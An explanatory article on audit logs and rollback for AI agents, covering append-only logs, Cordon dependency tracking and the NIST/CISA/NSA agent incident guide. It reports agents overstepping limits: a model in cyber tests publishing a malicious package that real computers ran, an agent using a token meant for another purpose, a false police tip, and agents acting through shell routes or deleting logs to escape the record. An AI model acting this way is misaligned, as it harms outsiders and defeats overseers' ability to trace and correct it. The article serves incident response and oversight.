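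A log can record actions that nothing can reverse. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In one, the model published a malicious package to a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it. No checkpoint at Anthropic could have undone that, but the company used its records to find the cases and warn those affected. Two of the organisations it contacted had not noticed anything. The commentary argues that testing companies should also record which configuration each run used, so that they can identify the affected runs if somebody discovers a faulty configuration three months later.

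Being able to restore a file can also lead an operator to relax other controls. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in their replay of recorded agent runs. They assumed that the runtime had saved a private copy before certain additions to files, so those calls no longer needed approval. Fifteen calls qualified, and all 15 test files could be restored exactly. Only one call came from a benign run. The other 14 came from runs containing a prompt-injection attack, although the calls weren't necessarily part of it. The policy still stopped all 29 calls that the researchers could link to a successful attack. The change therefore did no measured harm, but it spared users only one approval request in 1,904.

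### When a log records too little

A log helps with attribution only if it contains enough detail to tell a harmful task from a harmless one. Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, express this limit formally. Let H be the full history of a task and π(H) the part of it that a mechanism can observe. If H is harmful, H′ is harmless and

π(H) = π(H′),

then the mechanism can't reliably tell them apart. Chen and colleagues apply this to software that decides whether to release an effect, but it is equally true of a person reading a log afterwards. Suppose a log contains only the names of tools and the times of calls. An agent reads a system's logs, writes a summary and sends a Slack message. The three entries look the same whether or not the message contains a secret key.

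To trace a leak, an investigator needs to know which earlier events influenced the message, directly or through other events. Chen and colleagues call these events the effect's dependency set. Cordon records the links while the agent works. With an ordinary trace, the investigator has to infer them from the contents of each call, which may be easy after three calls but very hard after three hundred.

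### What does an agent gain from each?

The tests of AgentRewind with GPT-5.4 give an idea of how far a record helps without rollback. The agent that continued from its current state still had its conversation, a form of activity trace. It completed more tasks than an agent that went back to an earlier state without a note about the failure, but fewer than one that went back with a note.

These results support using a record and rollback together, at least when the agent itself has to continue the task. They don't show how quickly a person with a good log could have repaired the same damage, which would be the more useful comparison for an operator deciding whether rollback is worth building.

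*Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with long-term memory, finds more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. The works come from a search of research archives for 2023 to 2026, supplemented with older foundational work. The survey includes studies that build or test lasting state or document how it fails, and excludes applications that only use an existing memory tool. It describes its collection as a scoped map, so the finding doesn't measure how many products offer rollback.

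The survey treats audit and rollback as separate stages in the life of stored state. This separation fits the survey's three kinds of rollback, which need different records. To revert a stored fact, a runtime needs the old value and a list of whatever the agent derived from the new one. To compensate for a half-finished workflow, it needs an inverse for each completed step. To undo a payment, it also needs the bank's confirmation that the money has come back. The survey proposes a test, AOEP-v0, that scores how a system changes and recovers its state instead of how well it answers questions.

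### Keep the log outside the rollback

Rollback needs a log to find the right checkpoint or inverse, so a restore must not revert the log. Suppose the runtime keeps its log in the agent's working folder and saves a checkpoint of the folder before the first booking. After the car booking fails, it restores the folder. The log now ends before the flight booking, so the runtime has lost both booking references and can't cancel either booking. It has also lost the record that the car company had no cars, so the agent may try the same company again.

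The operator can avoid this by keeping the log in a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anybody to edit or delete old ones. Engineers call such a log append-only. The runtime then follows these steps:

1. It writes one entry before each call and another when the reply arrives.
2. When it restores a checkpoint, it adds an entry that names the checkpoint and starts a new attempt.
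3. Before the agent continues, it works out which outside effects still stand and tells the agent about them.

For the failed trip, a shortened version of the log might read:

| Entry | Attempt | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The runtime saves checkpoint A |
| 2 | 1 | The agent books flight F-118 for $400 |
| 3 | 1 | The agent books hotel room H-220 for $300 |
| 4 | 1 | The agent emails a confirmation to the client |
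| 5 | 1 | The car booking fails |
| 6 | 2 | The runtime restores checkpoint A |
| 7 | 2 | The hotel cancels H-220 and refunds $260 |

To find what still stands, the runtime subtracts the confirmed reversals from the completed outside effects:

{flight, hotel, email} − {hotel} = {flight, email}

If the runtime crashes after entry 7, its replacement can read the log, cancel the flight and send the client a correction. Without the log, it would have only the restored folder, which contains no sign of a trip.

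Git follows part of this pattern. Its reflog lists the commits that a branch has pointed to. When a user resets the branch, Git adds an entry to the reflog, so the user can still find the commit that the reset removed. But the reflog is in the project's folder, where an agent with shell access can delete it.

Cordon also seals an audit record of the undone work when a transaction aborts. Chen and colleagues require the surviving evidence to show whether each effect was committed, aborted, compensated or still pending.

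A runtime that keeps its log in a separate service depends on its connection to that service. If the connection drops and the runtime lets the agent continue, it may be unable to reverse the agent's actions during the outage. A sensible rule is to allow reads but refuse changes until the connection returns.

The log can also miss actions that bypass the runtime, such as a request sent from a shell. The service that receives a request usually keeps its own record, which the operator can compare with the log. If the bank statement shows a $400 payment that isn't in the runtime's log, the agent has acted through another route or the log is incomplete. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends relying on such outside records and treating the agent's own account as a claim that needs evidence.

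### The US guide to agent incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA) published a guide with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Its title refers to "super intelligence", which is now US executive agencies' official term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it can also apply to companies that use them.

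National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes what the guide asks for at each stage. The requests about evidence go well beyond a recovery log:

- Keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning.
- Make sure agents can't reach or interfere with the logs.
- Preserve the model, its checkpoints, its working environment and any rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them.
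- Have people verify the main facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family.

For recovery, the guide recommends revoking any credentials the agent has accessed and rebuilding the affected systems from verified versions of the model, software and tool settings. Before the agent restarts, the operator should confirm that logging, monitoring and shutdown controls work. The operator should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and document the remaining risk.

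This kind of recovery makes it safe to restart the agent, but it doesn't reverse payments or messages. Under the guide, operators should respond to harm to outsiders by notifying the people affected and sharing timelines and transcripts with them.

It is better to stop the agent and save the damaged state as evidence before restoring a clean checkpoint, because the restore may destroy the files and running programs that would explain the incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident by running the agent again. This is another reason to save evidence early, and it means that a replay should use the recorded actions.

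The Mitiga executive argues that the guide leaves gaps for organisations affected by an agent's mistakes. For example, its list of things to monitor covers the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act. At PocketOS, where the agent used a token meant for another purpose, a record of token use would have been important evidence.

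### How long should an operator keep the log?

People may discover a mistake long after the agent made it. According to the TechRadar article, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days. If an operator deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence of such a message would be gone six weeks before anybody looked for it. People can still use an old log to find out what happened, even when restoring a checkpoint of the same age would erase months of legitimate work.

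Keeping a full activity trace is risky because it may contain passwords, medical details or the contents of private emails, which anyone with access to the log can read. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guide's requests with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident occurs. An append-only log makes this harder because nobody can remove individual entries. The operator can encrypt each client's personal details with a separate key and keep the keys outside the log. If it has to delete a client's data, it destroys that client's key, which makes the details unreadable but leaves the entries and their hashes intact.
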